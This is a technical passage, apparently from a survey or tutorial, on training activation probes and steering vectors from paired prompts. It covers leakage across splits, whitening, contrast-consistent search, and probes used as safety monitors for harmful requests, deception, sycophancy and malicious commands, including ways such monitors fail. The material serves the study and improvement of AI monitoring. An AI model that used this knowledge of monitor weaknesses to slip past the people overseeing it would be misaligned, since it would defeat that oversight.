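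Texts of equal length can still carry traces of how they were made. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a creative-writing dataset whose builders balanced length and removed duplicates but missed a template that a moderator bot had left in the texts. Listing the three-word sequences that occur mostly in one class would have exposed it. When the two classes come from different sources, typography and author biographies can also reveal which class a text belongs to. In a dataset of captions, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 after both classes had been cleaned in the same way.

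While generating the data, Wu and Wei look for words that keep appearing on only one side of the pairs, and they have later pairs use those words on the other side. This keeps any single word from predicting the label, but combinations of words or a slight difference in tone could still predict it.

Removing cues makes the task harder. On several public safety datasets, Wu and Wei's probes came close to their best score with only 32 labelled examples, and they say that the label can be predicted from the words alone on many such datasets. On their own set of true and false statements, probes on models with up to 72 billion parameters were still near chance with few labels. Part of this gap may arise because judging whether a statement is true can be harder than recognising a dangerous request.

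### Keeping both members in the same split

If a builder shuffles all the examples and holds out a fifth to test the probe, one member of a pair often ends up in the training set and the other in the test set.

Suppose there are 20 pairs, each on a different topic. Each topic shifts both members of its pair by 3 in its own direction, at right angles to the other topics' directions. Along the direction for harm, harmful requests lie at +0.5 and harmless ones at −0.5. The training set contains one member of every pair, 10 harmful and 10 harmless, and the test set contains their partners.

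The mean-difference probe has a weight of 1 for harm. It also has a weight of 3/10 = 0.3 for each topic whose harmful member was in the training set, and −0.3 for each of the others. A harmless test request whose harmful partner was in the training set gets

score = 1 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.4

The threshold is 0, so the probe calls the harmless request harmful. Likewise, every harmful test request scores −0.4 and is called harmless, so accuracy is 0%. If the probe is trained on 10 complete pairs instead, with the same model and requests, the topic shifts cancel, the topic weights are zero, and the probe classifies all the remaining requests correctly.

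With 200 topics instead of 20, the topic weights shrink to 0.03 and the mean-difference probe gets every answer right despite the bad split. Logistic regression is more vulnerable to such a split because it can give each topic as much weight as it needs to fit the training labels. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained logistic probes on 852 activations to detect when a passage contradicts what the model has memorised. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance, when the split ignored pairs, and 56% when it kept both versions of each example together.

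Splitting a pair between the training and test sets can also inflate a score. Some probes learn from the difference between the two members' activations, Δ = h₁ − h₂. Kirin's original dataset contained every difference twice, as Δ with a positive label and as −Δ with a negative one. Since w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ), a probe that classifies Δ correctly in training must also classify −Δ correctly in the test set. The study first reported an accuracy of 84.5% for this probe, but the accuracy was 61.5% with pairs kept together and the length limit corrected.

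A second probe in the same study scored each reply separately, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. Its accuracy was 21.75% before the corrections and 54.9% after them. Kirin had cited the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but has since withdrawn that evidence. When the probes ranked the same pairs after the corrections, they differed by 0.7 points.

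Several pairs can also share a source. If a builder puts one request into 50 jailbreak templates, all 50 versions belong in the same split, and pairs on the same narrow topic may need to stay together too. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which studies hallucinations using questions about scientists, a small neural network scored AUROCs of 0.68–0.77 on three models when all questions about a person were in the same split, and 0.86–0.90 when individual questions were assigned at random. Another detector gained less than 0.03 from random assignment, so how much it inflates the score depends heavily on the detection method.

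Exact copies are the extreme case of leakage between training and test data. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) includes a control experiment designed to have no signal for a probe to detect. The probe still scored close to 1.0 because identical or nearly identical activations were in both the training and test data. Grouping the duplicates before splitting the data removed the leak.

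As a safeguard, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends assigning each group to a split by a hash, a fixed calculation on the group's name. A random shuffle can move groups between splits when the dataset grows, even with the same random seed.

### CG-Probes: pairs from patients' questions

*CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek et al., 2026) used most of these steps to screen questions from cancer patients. The team started with 79,658 Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website and worked with oncologists to define scales from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. Few real queries were urgent enough to train on, so a language model rewrote low-grade queries as higher-grade ones with the same topic, length and register. For example, it might rewrite a question about a cough as a report of being unable to breathe. A different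 model then graded each rewrite without seeing the target grade, and the team kept only the rewrites where the two grades matched, which were 94% for medical urgency and 90% for psychological urgency.

The probe is the average difference between the higher-grade variants and their grade-0 partners. The team grouped the queries into topic clusters and put each cluster in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so the test topics did not appear in the training data.

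CG-Probes works on text embeddings rather than a language model's internal activations. An embedding model turns a whole query into one output vector, so the method doesn't need access to any model's internals. The same pairing procedure would work on activations, but the scores may differ.

On 90 real queries, the team measured agreement with the oncologists' grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The probe scored 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, while two oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78 and 0.96 respectively. Two open-weight language models scored 0.64 and 0.72 for medical urgency and 0.76 and 0.89 for psychological urgency. Neither model differed significantly from the probe on either measure, but with so few queries, the team could have missed a sizeable difference. The probe's scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team picked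 the best of 13 combinations of embedding model and instruction on these same queries.

The medical probe missed none of 28 real emergencies, while the smaller of the two language models missed eight. But the probe escalated 19.5% of 133 benign queries, and that language model escalated none.

In each urgency pair, a language model wrote the higher-grade query and a patient wrote the other, so a probe could have learned to detect machine-written text. For medical urgency, there is evidence against this. Raising a query's grade changed the probe's score 3.7 times as much as paraphrasing it did, and the probe did about equally well on real and synthetic queries. For psychological urgency, that ratio was 6.2, but the logs contained only two real queries of the highest grade, so there is little evidence about how the probe handles genuine statements of suicidal intent.

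When an example had no partner, the team subtracted the average grade-0 query from the same cluster or, if that wasn't available, from the whole dataset. A true partner existed for 79% of the top-grade examples for medical urgency, 54% for psychological urgency and none for topic sensitivity, where 82% of the examples used the whole-dataset average. Topic explained 12%, 22% and 81% of the variance in the three probes' scores, respectively, and the sensitivity probe's agreement with the oncologists was only 0.49. Missing partners probably explain only part of the sensitivity probe's poor results, because its scale measures how sensitive the subject itself is, so two queries on the same subject can't differ in sensitivity.

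## Training a probe on pairs

Some methods train the probe's weights only on the difference between the two members of each pair, while others treat each member as a separate example. The choice matters most when the probe has to score a prompt without its partner.

### Five training methods

Call the activation of the positive member of pair i hᵢ⁺, that of its partner hᵢ⁻, and the difference between them Δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. With n pairs, the simplest method averages the differences:

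w = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

The builder runs every prompt through the model and reads the activations at the same layer, using the same rule for combining tokens. The builder then subtracts within each pair and averages the differences. This requires no fitting, but the builder still has to choose a threshold.

Another option is the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they spread out most. It can point in a very different direction from the average difference. Suppose the harmful member of each pair is 1 unit higher on a harm axis. On a length axis, it is 3 units higher in half of the pairs and 3 units lower in the other half. The length differences cancel in the average, which is (1, 0). The principal component depends on the mean squares instead, which are 1 for harm and 9 for length, so it lies along the length axis and ranks only half of the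 pairs correctly.

The principal component can also miss a shift that all pairs share. Standard software subtracts the mean of the differences before it measures their spread, and that mean is the shift the builder wants. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers a case where every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging recovers the vector exactly, while the principal component follows the direction in which the differences vary most. One variant in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, avoids the problem by subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. This leaves Δᵢ/2 and −Δᵢ/2, whose mean is already zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. A principal component also has no inherent sign, since v and −v describe the same line, so *EasySteer* reverses it if the positive members score lower on average.

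Logistic regression on the differences looks for weights that make w·Δᵢ positive in as many pairs as possible, by minimising

Σ ln(1 + e^(−w·Δᵢ))

plus the usual penalty on large weights. The constant b has dropped out because it adds the same amount to both members' scores. This method therefore doesn't produce a threshold either.

A margin loss is similar, but it ignores pairs that the probe already ranks correctly by a wide enough gap:

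Σ max(0, m − w·Δᵢ)

If the positive member outscores its partner by at least the margin m, the pair adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise it adds the shortfall. With m = 1, a gap of 0.4 adds 0.6, and a gap of −0.4, where the ranking is wrong, adds 1.4. The penalty on large weights is essential because without it the probe could reach any margin just by multiplying w by a large number.

The last method pools all the members and fits an ordinary logistic regression to them, without telling it which ones are partners:

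Σ [ln(1 + e^(−(w·hᵢ⁺ + b))) + ln(1 + e^(w·hᵢ⁻ + b))]

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) both fit their logistic probes this way. The second paper uses pairs of short-term and long-term choices. Before fitting, it rescales each of the 2,560 entries of an activation to the same variance, because the penalty on weights would otherwise affect entries with different variances unequally. It saves the scaling constants and applies them to any new data that the probe scores.

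### The average difference equals the difference of averages

Subtracting within pairs seems to use information that a plain comparison of the two classes would lose. For the average, it doesn't:

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁻ = μ₊ − μ₋

The left side is the average within-pair difference, and the right side is the mean-difference direction computed from the same examples without pairing. If someone shuffled the harmless members so that each harmful request about malware was paired with a harmless one about tax records, every Δᵢ would change, but their average would stay the same.

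Pairs still improve the estimate, because they put the same topics in both classes. Suppose a builder collects 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests independently, and topics shift activations along some axis with a standard deviation of 3. Even if both collections are drawn from the same range of topics, their averages will differ along that axis by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 × √(2/100), or about 0.42. Matched pairs remove this error. If the two collections contain different mixes of topics, as real ones usually do, unpaired data also has a systematic error that more examples won't reduce. A dataset with ten harmful and ten harmless requests on each topic would also remove both errors, without matching individual requests.

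The equality holds only if every example counts once. If one harmless request serves as the partner of several harmful ones, it appears several times in the average of the differences. Rescaling each difference to the same length before averaging also breaks the equality.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compute the direction μ₊ − μ₋ on pairs for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and write that the subtraction cancels whatever each pair shares. This is true of the direction, but not of the scores later computed from it for single prompts.

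### Ranking pairs without judging prompts

Suppose each activation has only two entries, and harmful requests differ from their harmless partners by (1, 0.5) on average. Both members of a pair have the same topic offset added to their second entry. This offset is normally distributed across pairs, with a standard deviation of 3. Each member also has its own normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each entry.

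Averaged over many pairs, the difference is w = (1, 0.5). With w as the probe, the harmful partner in a pair scores higher than the other by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 on average. The topic offset is the same in both scores and cancels, so only noise makes the gap vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The average gap is nearly eight times that, so the probe ranks virtually every pair correctly.

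The average gap between harmful and harmless prompts is still 1.25 when the probe scores them one at a time, but the topic now adds 0.5 times its offset to each score. Together with the noise, this gives the scores within each class a standard deviation of about 1.50. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then

AUROC = Φ(1.25 / (1.50 × √2)) ≈ 0.72

The best common threshold is 0, halfway between the class averages of −0.625 and 0.625, and its accuracy is Φ(0.625/1.50), or about 66%. A harmless request with a topic offset of +3 scores −0.625 + 1.5 = 0.875, so the probe flags it. A harmful request with an offset of −3 scores −0.875, so the probe misses it.

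The probe equals the true shift p exactly, but p overlaps with the topic direction, so topic affects the score of any prompt scored without its partner. The training loss doesn't reflect this effect because it depends only on the differences Δᵢ, and the shared offset cancels from every Δᵢ whatever weight the probe gives the second axis.

The other methods that use only differences have the same blind spot, as the table shows for a large number of pairs:

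| Training method | Direction | Pair ranking | AUROC on single prompts | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | (1, 0.5) | nearly 100% | 0.72 | 66% |
| First principal component of the differences, without subtracting their mean | (1, 0.5) | nearly 100% | 0.72 | 66% |
| Logistic regression or margin loss on the differences | about (1, 0.5) | nearly 100% | about 0.72 | about 66% |
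| Pooled logistic regression | about (1, 0.0006) | nearly 100% | nearly 1 | nearly 100% |
| Whitened average difference | (1, 0.0006) | nearly 100% | nearly 1 | nearly 100% |

Some monitors can avoid the problem by constructing the missing member of the pair. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) turns each claim into a pair by asking whether it is true and appending either "Yes" or "No". Its probes score the difference between the two activations, so both members share the claim's topic at test time as well as in training. A monitor for harmful requests can't do this, because adding a word to a user's request doesn't produce a harmless counterpart.

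### Why whitening and pooling work

Whitening corrects the probe. To compute the within-class covariance Σ, the builder subtracts μ₊ from every harmful activation and μ₋ from every harmless one, then measures how the remainders vary and covary. The whitened probe is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In the illustration, the variance is 0.1² = 0.01 along the first axis and 3² + 0.1² = 9.01 along the second, and the two axes don't covary. Whitening therefore divides the first entry of (1, 0.5) by 0.01 and the second by 9.01, which gives (100, 0.055). Only the ratio of the entries affects the ranking, so this is the same direction as (1, 0.0006). The average scores of the two classes are now ten standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is almost exactly 1. The probe now gives the second axis almost no weight, which removes almost all of the interference from the topic but also loses a little evidence of harm.

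The covariance used for whitening has to come from the individual members of the pairs, not from their differences. The topic offset cancels in the differences, so their covariance contains only noise, with a variance of 0.02 on each axis. Whitening with it rescales both axes equally and leaves the AUROC at 0.72.

Pooled logistic regression finds nearly the same direction as whitening without computing a covariance. If the probe puts a lot of weight on the second axis, harmless requests with large positive offsets get high scores and harmful requests with large negative offsets get low ones. These confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy, so training reduces that weight. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies how models represent true and false statements, proves that the two directions are the same if there is infinite data and both classes have the same covariance.

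A ranking loss can also penalise the offset if it compares examples from different pairs as well as partners. With 500 pairs, AUROC covers 250,000 comparisons, only 500 of them between partners. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) tests five losses that approximate AUROC in this way, including logistic, hinge and squared losses. The squared loss is easy to solve by hand. Minimising the average of (1 − w·D)² over a set of differences D gives a direction proportional to C⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean of the differences and C is their covariance.

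Between partners, both variances in C are 0.02, so the solution in the illustration is (1, 0.5). Between all harmful and all harmless requests, the topics no longer match, so the second variance rises to 18.02 and the solution becomes (1, 0.0006). The average δ is the same in both cases. The solution changes because requests on different topics are compared, which subtracting within pairs was meant to prevent. The builder should therefore match topics when writing the data but let training compare requests across topics.

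None of this helps if harm shifts activations only along the topic axis. If the shift in the illustration were (0, 0.5) instead of (1, 0.5), a probe on the second axis would still rank 99.98% of the pairs correctly, but its AUROC on single prompts would be 0.55. The first axis would contain no information about harm, so no linear probe could do better.

### Enough pairs and enough topics

The covariance is easy to estimate with two axes, but an activation with 4,096 entries has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct values. With 500 pairs, the 1,000 activations vary around their class means in at most 998 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,098 others. Σ then has no inverse, and approximating one could give enormous weight to directions that seem to vary little only because the sample is small.

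A common remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting, but too large a constant undoes the correction. In the illustration, adding 1 keeps the AUROC above 0.999, while adding 10 reduces it to 0.84. As λ grows, the result approaches the plain averaged difference, whose AUROC is 0.72. The penalty in pooled logistic regression involves a similar trade-off. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* fits 2,560 weights to 480 examples (80% of its 600 prompts), so the penalty strongly influences which of many possible solutions it finds.

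Rescaling each entry separately, as that work does, is a partial form of whitening that needs only one variance per entry. This rescaling would be enough in the illustration, because the topic lies exactly along one axis. But a real topic usually shifts many entries together, and separate rescaling doesn't account for how they covary.

The number of topics matters as well as the number of prompts. If 500 pairs cover only ten topics, the topic offsets vary in at most nine dimensions, however many requests each topic has. A topic that never appears in training contributes nothing to Σ and causes no errors for pooled regression to correct. If all the training pairs in the illustration share one topic, the second axis shows only noise. Whitening then leaves (1, 0.5) unchanged, and the probe fails when users raise other topics.

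Generating many variants of a few examples is a poor substitute for varied examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim started with one to ten real spam emails and had a language model write more. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.026 on average. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, especially with very few real emails. They took this as a sign that the probes had begun to overfit to the style of the generated emails.

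Ordinary unpaired prompts could help estimate the spread, because including them in Σ requires only a class label. They shouldn't go into the class averages, because they would bring back the topic imbalance that pairing removed. In tests on unpaired data, extra negatives sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. With one to ten spam emails, Tyagi and Heimersheim's five best probes gained an average of 0.045 AUROC when trained with 1,750 legitimate emails instead of a number equal to the spam emails. On text messages, which the probes had not seen in training, the extra emails raised AUROC by only 0.012, and they lowered it by 0.011 when there were 50 to 150 spam emails.

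The spread may also be different in use, even if the sample is large and varied. *The Geometry of Truth* applies whitened weights only to held-out data from the same dataset and uses the plain mean difference on other datasets. The builder of a safety monitor should therefore estimate Σ from prompts as close as possible to the expected traffic.

### Removing a topic without labelling it

Covariance can also reduce the damage from unbalanced training data. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), a method that removes unwanted directions from a mean-based steering vector. CCS also stands for contrast-consistent search, a different method that trains a probe on pairs without labels.

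Contrastive Covariance Steering needs examples of several concepts. It first averages the activations for each concept, then averages those averages to get a grand mean, μ_G. The difference between the target concept's average and the grand mean is the starting direction, δₜ. For each concept c, it also computes a scatter matrix S_c, which is like a covariance matrix except that it measures variation around μ_G instead of the concept's own average. The next step compares the target's scatter with the average scatter of the other concepts:

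Aₜ = Sₜ − r × (average S_c of the other concepts)

The number r sets how strongly the method penalises variation in the other concepts. With r = 1, a direction with a scatter of 2 for the target and an average of 0.5 for the others gets a value of 1.5. A direction with 4 for the target and 9 for the others gets −5. The method keeps the k directions with the highest values (the leading eigenvectors of Aₜ) and projects δₜ onto them. It does not require anyone to name or label a topic.

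To test this, Xenos and colleagues took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups by their activations. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. They then steered a model with the vector from each set. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

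| Steering vector | Training topics | Score | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based, δₜ | Natural mix | 0.565 | – |
| Mean-based, δₜ | Skewed | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Projected by Contrastive Covariance Steering | Skewed | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| δₜ with the known topic direction removed | Skewed | 0.583 | – |

When the topics were skewed, the mean-based vector lost 46% of its score and pointed mostly along the topic direction. The projected vector kept 88% of its score from the natural mix, which implies that it scored about 0.62 on that mix. It therefore led the mean-based vector by about 0.05 on the natural mix and by 0.24 on the skewed data, so most of its advantage on the skewed data comes from being less affected by the topic skew. It also came close to the vector from which the researchers had removed the topic using topic labels.

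The experiment measures steering, and a good steering vector isn't necessarily a good detector. The cosines are still directly relevant to probes, because the skewed mean difference would also pick up the topic if a builder used it to score prompts. The formula for Contrastive Covariance Steering removes a topic only if the other concepts vary along it, so a topic that occurs only with the target concept can look like part of the concept.

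Many safety datasets also have only two classes, harmful and harmless, and the method works better with more. In a separate test with 20 target concepts, scores were markedly higher with five to ten other concepts added than with only one concept-free class for comparison. Scores peaked with 20 added concepts and fell with 50. The method has even more trouble with perfectly matched pairs. If harm shifts activations without changing their spread, both classes have the same scatter around the grand mean, and with r = 1, Aₜ is zero in every direction. Whitening suits such data better because it needs only one within-class covariance rather than a contrast between classes.

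### Why weights and mean differences diverge

A whitened or logistic probe can point in a very different direction from the difference between the class averages, even when both come from the same data and there is no confound. This is because the probe's weights are fitted to tell the classes apart, which can require using a feature that has nothing to do with the property, while the difference between the averages only describes where the classes lie relative to each other.

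Suppose harm shifts only the first of two axes, by 1, and topics shift both axes by the same random amount, again with a standard deviation of 3. The mean difference, (1, 0), has an AUROC of only 0.59 as a probe, because the topic moves the first axis far more than harm does. Since the second axis varies with topic but not with harm, subtracting it from the first, with weights of (1, −1), cancels the topic and leaves the shift of 1 due to harm. With noise of 0.1 on each axis, this probe's AUROC is nearly 1. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. Someone who read the second probe's weights as a description of harm would wrongly conclude that harmful requests have low values on the second axis.

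*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) measured this divergence in 150 logistic probes covering 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two models. The probes predicted whether an activation from the model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer if inserted into a prompt that demanded an immediate answer. The researchers multiplied each probe's weights by the covariance of the activations to get its activation pattern, which shows how the activations vary with the probe's output. The patterns had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference between the class averages. The median cosine similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

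Much of the 0.99 follows from algebra. Whitening multiplies the mean difference by Σ⁻¹, and computing the pattern multiplies the result by Σ, so the pattern of a fully whitened probe is the mean difference. The low cosines for the weights are more informative because they show that the probes relied heavily on cancelling variation that the two classes shared. The weights also depended more on the training questions than the mean differences did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The weights of those two versions had a median cosine of 0.82 on LLaMA and 0.84 on Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences.

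Which direction is better depends on its use. *The Geometry of Truth* added directions learned from statements about cities to a model's activations while the model judged Spanish translations. On its scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements as true as confidently as it does real ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77, although both classified these translations with very similar accuracy. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 0.55 and 0.58.

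Bajwa and Poesio compared the two kinds of direction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same pairs for both. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected the behaviour better and the mean difference steered it better, as expected if the logistic weights cancel shared variation. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. They attribute the reversal partly to the data, so a builder can't assume that pooled logistic regression will detect every property better and should test both on unpaired prompts.

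## Learning from pairs without labels

Every method in the previous section requires the builder to label which member of a pair is positive. People can't supply that label for questions they can't answer reliably, and a probe trained on their best guesses may learn what people believe instead of what is true. Some methods therefore use no labels and rely on the fact that exactly one of two opposite answers is right.

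### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. The method takes yes-or-no questions and appends each answer in turn, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One answer in each pair is correct, but the training data doesn't record which. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records an activation from each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

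The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the answer word. In the additive model used earlier,

h⁺ = c + a_yes + τ·d/2

h⁻ = c + a_no − τ·d/2

Here c is the effect of the question, a_yes and a_no are the effects of the answer words, and d is the shift from false to true. The sign τ is 1 if "yes" is the right answer and −1 if "no" is. If both kinds of question are equally common, τ averages to zero, so the mean of the "Yes" group is c̄ + a_yes and the mean of the "No" group is c̄ + a_no, where c̄ is the average of c. Subtracting each group's own mean leaves

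h̃⁺ = (c − c̄) + τ·d/2

h̃⁻ = (c − c̄) − τ·d/2

This subtraction removes the constant effect of the answer word. Truth remains because its sign varies from question to question. Any other feature that flips within the pair and varies in the same way also remains. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character called Alice thinks, and she favours "yes" in half of them. "Yes" agrees with her in those prompts, and "No" agrees with her in the others. Agreement with Alice then adds its own vector with a varying sign, just as truth does, so the subtraction doesn't remove it.

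A linear probe with a sigmoid turns the two centred activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each text is true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of two opposite answers should sum to one, and the second rewards confidence. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but the second term adds 0.25 to its loss. To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "yes" in this example.

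If the content of a question raises the scores of both members of a pair, their probabilities sum to more than one. The consistency term penalises this error, so training reduces the weight on that content. Training on differences alone does not penalise it.

Swapping the two outputs, to 0.2 and 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05, so a probe for falsehood fits as well as a probe for truth. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the outputs gave the higher accuracy, so they used the test labels to make one binary choice. They also describe a way to make that choice, in principle, without labels.

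Burns and colleagues' probe, trained without labels, averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the unlabeled probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that activations might reveal the right answer even when the output is wrong, although the wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models.

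### Whichever feature is most prominent

The loss has no term for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any binary feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. The probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent.

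The proof establishes that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. A feature of the question alone, such as having an even number of words, is the same in both members of a pair, so a probe that detected only that feature would give both members the same output and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect a combination, "even and yes, or odd and no", and the activations may not represent that combination along any single direction.

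Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in 2023, using models that are now old, mainly Chinchilla-70B. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The results of contrast-consistent search varied with its random starting weights, and in a substantial number of its 50 runs, the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two other unlabelled methods, clustering and the first principal component of the centred differences, also mostly sorted by the added word.

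A more realistic version stated Alice's opinion of each review, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also called Alice an expert whose answers everyone copies, which probably made her opinion unusually prominent, because knowing it helps a model predict the next word. A third experiment described only her general attitude, in the same words every time, without stating her opinion of any particular text. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes still learned to predict what she would say.

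The confidence term helps explain why prominence matters so much. Suppose truth shifts activations by 1, and agreement with Alice shifts them by 3 in a perpendicular direction. If we ignore the questions' content, a probe with weights of length 1 along the truth direction outputs 0.62 and 0.38, for a loss of 0.14. A probe with weights of the same length along the agreement direction outputs 0.82 and 0.18, for a loss of only 0.03. Longer weights would make the truth probe just as confident, but training lowers the loss faster along the agreement direction.

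Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, confirmed this by removing one term at a time on Llama-2-7B. Without the confidence term, accuracy fell from 99% to 70% on statements about cities and from 87% to 60% on film reviews. Without the consistency term, accuracy was still 98% and 81%. They also found that the confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary most. Much of the method's success therefore depends on datasets in which truth is one of those directions, and the logic of negation contributes less than the method's name suggests.

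Pairs can also contain a competing feature by accident. COPA is a dataset of short multiple-choice questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. On activations at the answer word, contrast-consistent search had a median accuracy of 55% over 30 runs, and the best run reached 68%. Schouten and Bloem replaced the search with a calculation that ranks every direction by how strongly the two members of a pair take opposite values along it. Two directions stood out. The first tracked sentiment, because the two options often differ in how pleasant they are (after a host serves dinner, his guests go hungry or are gracious). The second had 70% accuracy at identifying the right answer. A probe builder can use this ranking to check the data, since more than one prominent direction suggests that the pairs differ in more than one way.

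*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes changing the subtraction instead. The method sorts the pairs into clusters by their activations and normalises each cluster separately. If one cluster holds only the prompts in which "Yes" agrees with Alice, that agreement adds the same vector to every "Yes" member of the cluster, and subtracting the cluster's mean removes the vector along with the effect of the answer word. This works only if the clusters form around the unwanted feature, because if they form around the right answer, the same step removes the truth signal.

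### Harder tests for unlabelled probes

Most of these methods became known for their results on convenient datasets, where truth was the most prominent feature, both answers were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In February 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* removed these properties one at a time, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It tested probes and prompting methods that use no labels, as well as "easy-to-hard" probes, which are trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then tested on the harder task.

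| Difficulty | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Competing feature | Two solutions to a maths problem, with a professor endorsing one at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| Competing feature | The same, with extra punctuation in one solution instead | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Competing feature | The same, with one solution in another tense instead | Most stayed within 2 points |
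| Competing feature | Political statements that are true or false and lean left or right | Most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about facts |
| Competing feature | News-site comments that may be toxic or sexually explicit | When asked about explicit content, nearly all matched toxicity about as well or better |
| Unbalanced training data | Sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of them safe | No method that trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 |
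| No right answer | Maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Scores for opinions were about as confident as scores for maths |

The professor endorses the wrong solution as often as the right one, so his opinion does not help a probe trained on correct labels predict them. Without labels, the result depended on how prominent the competing feature was, which would explain why an endorsement harmed the results far more than a change of tense.

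The study uses probes trained on correct labels as a ceiling. The contrast with this ceiling is clearest on the mixture of maths and opinions. The labelled probe scored correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and opinions in between, whereas contrast-consistent search separated the maths from the opinions instead of the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. The labelled probe had a considerable advantage because its training data gave every opinion a target of 0.5. Some of the other methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none gave noticeably less confident scores to the opinions.

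When trained only on incorrect maths solutions, contrast-consistent search and the principal component did about as well as when trained on balanced data, or better. This is surprising because τ is always −1 if every claim is false, so subtracting the group means should remove truth together with the answer word. Training only on correct solutions made both methods significantly worse, as the formula predicts. The additive model does not explain why the two cases differ.

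The computer-command case is the safety-relevant one, because a developer looking for rare malicious behaviour will have mostly harmless examples. The easy-to-hard probe isn't trained on these commands, so their imbalance can't affect it. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

One proposed remedy is to combine 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading principal components, in the hope that some of them track truth. The probes are added one by one, and any probe that disagrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples is reversed. The other remedy uses the easy labelled data, either by adding a labelled loss on number comparisons to the loss of contrast-consistent search or by giving more weight to ensemble members that do well on those comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the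 easy data gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

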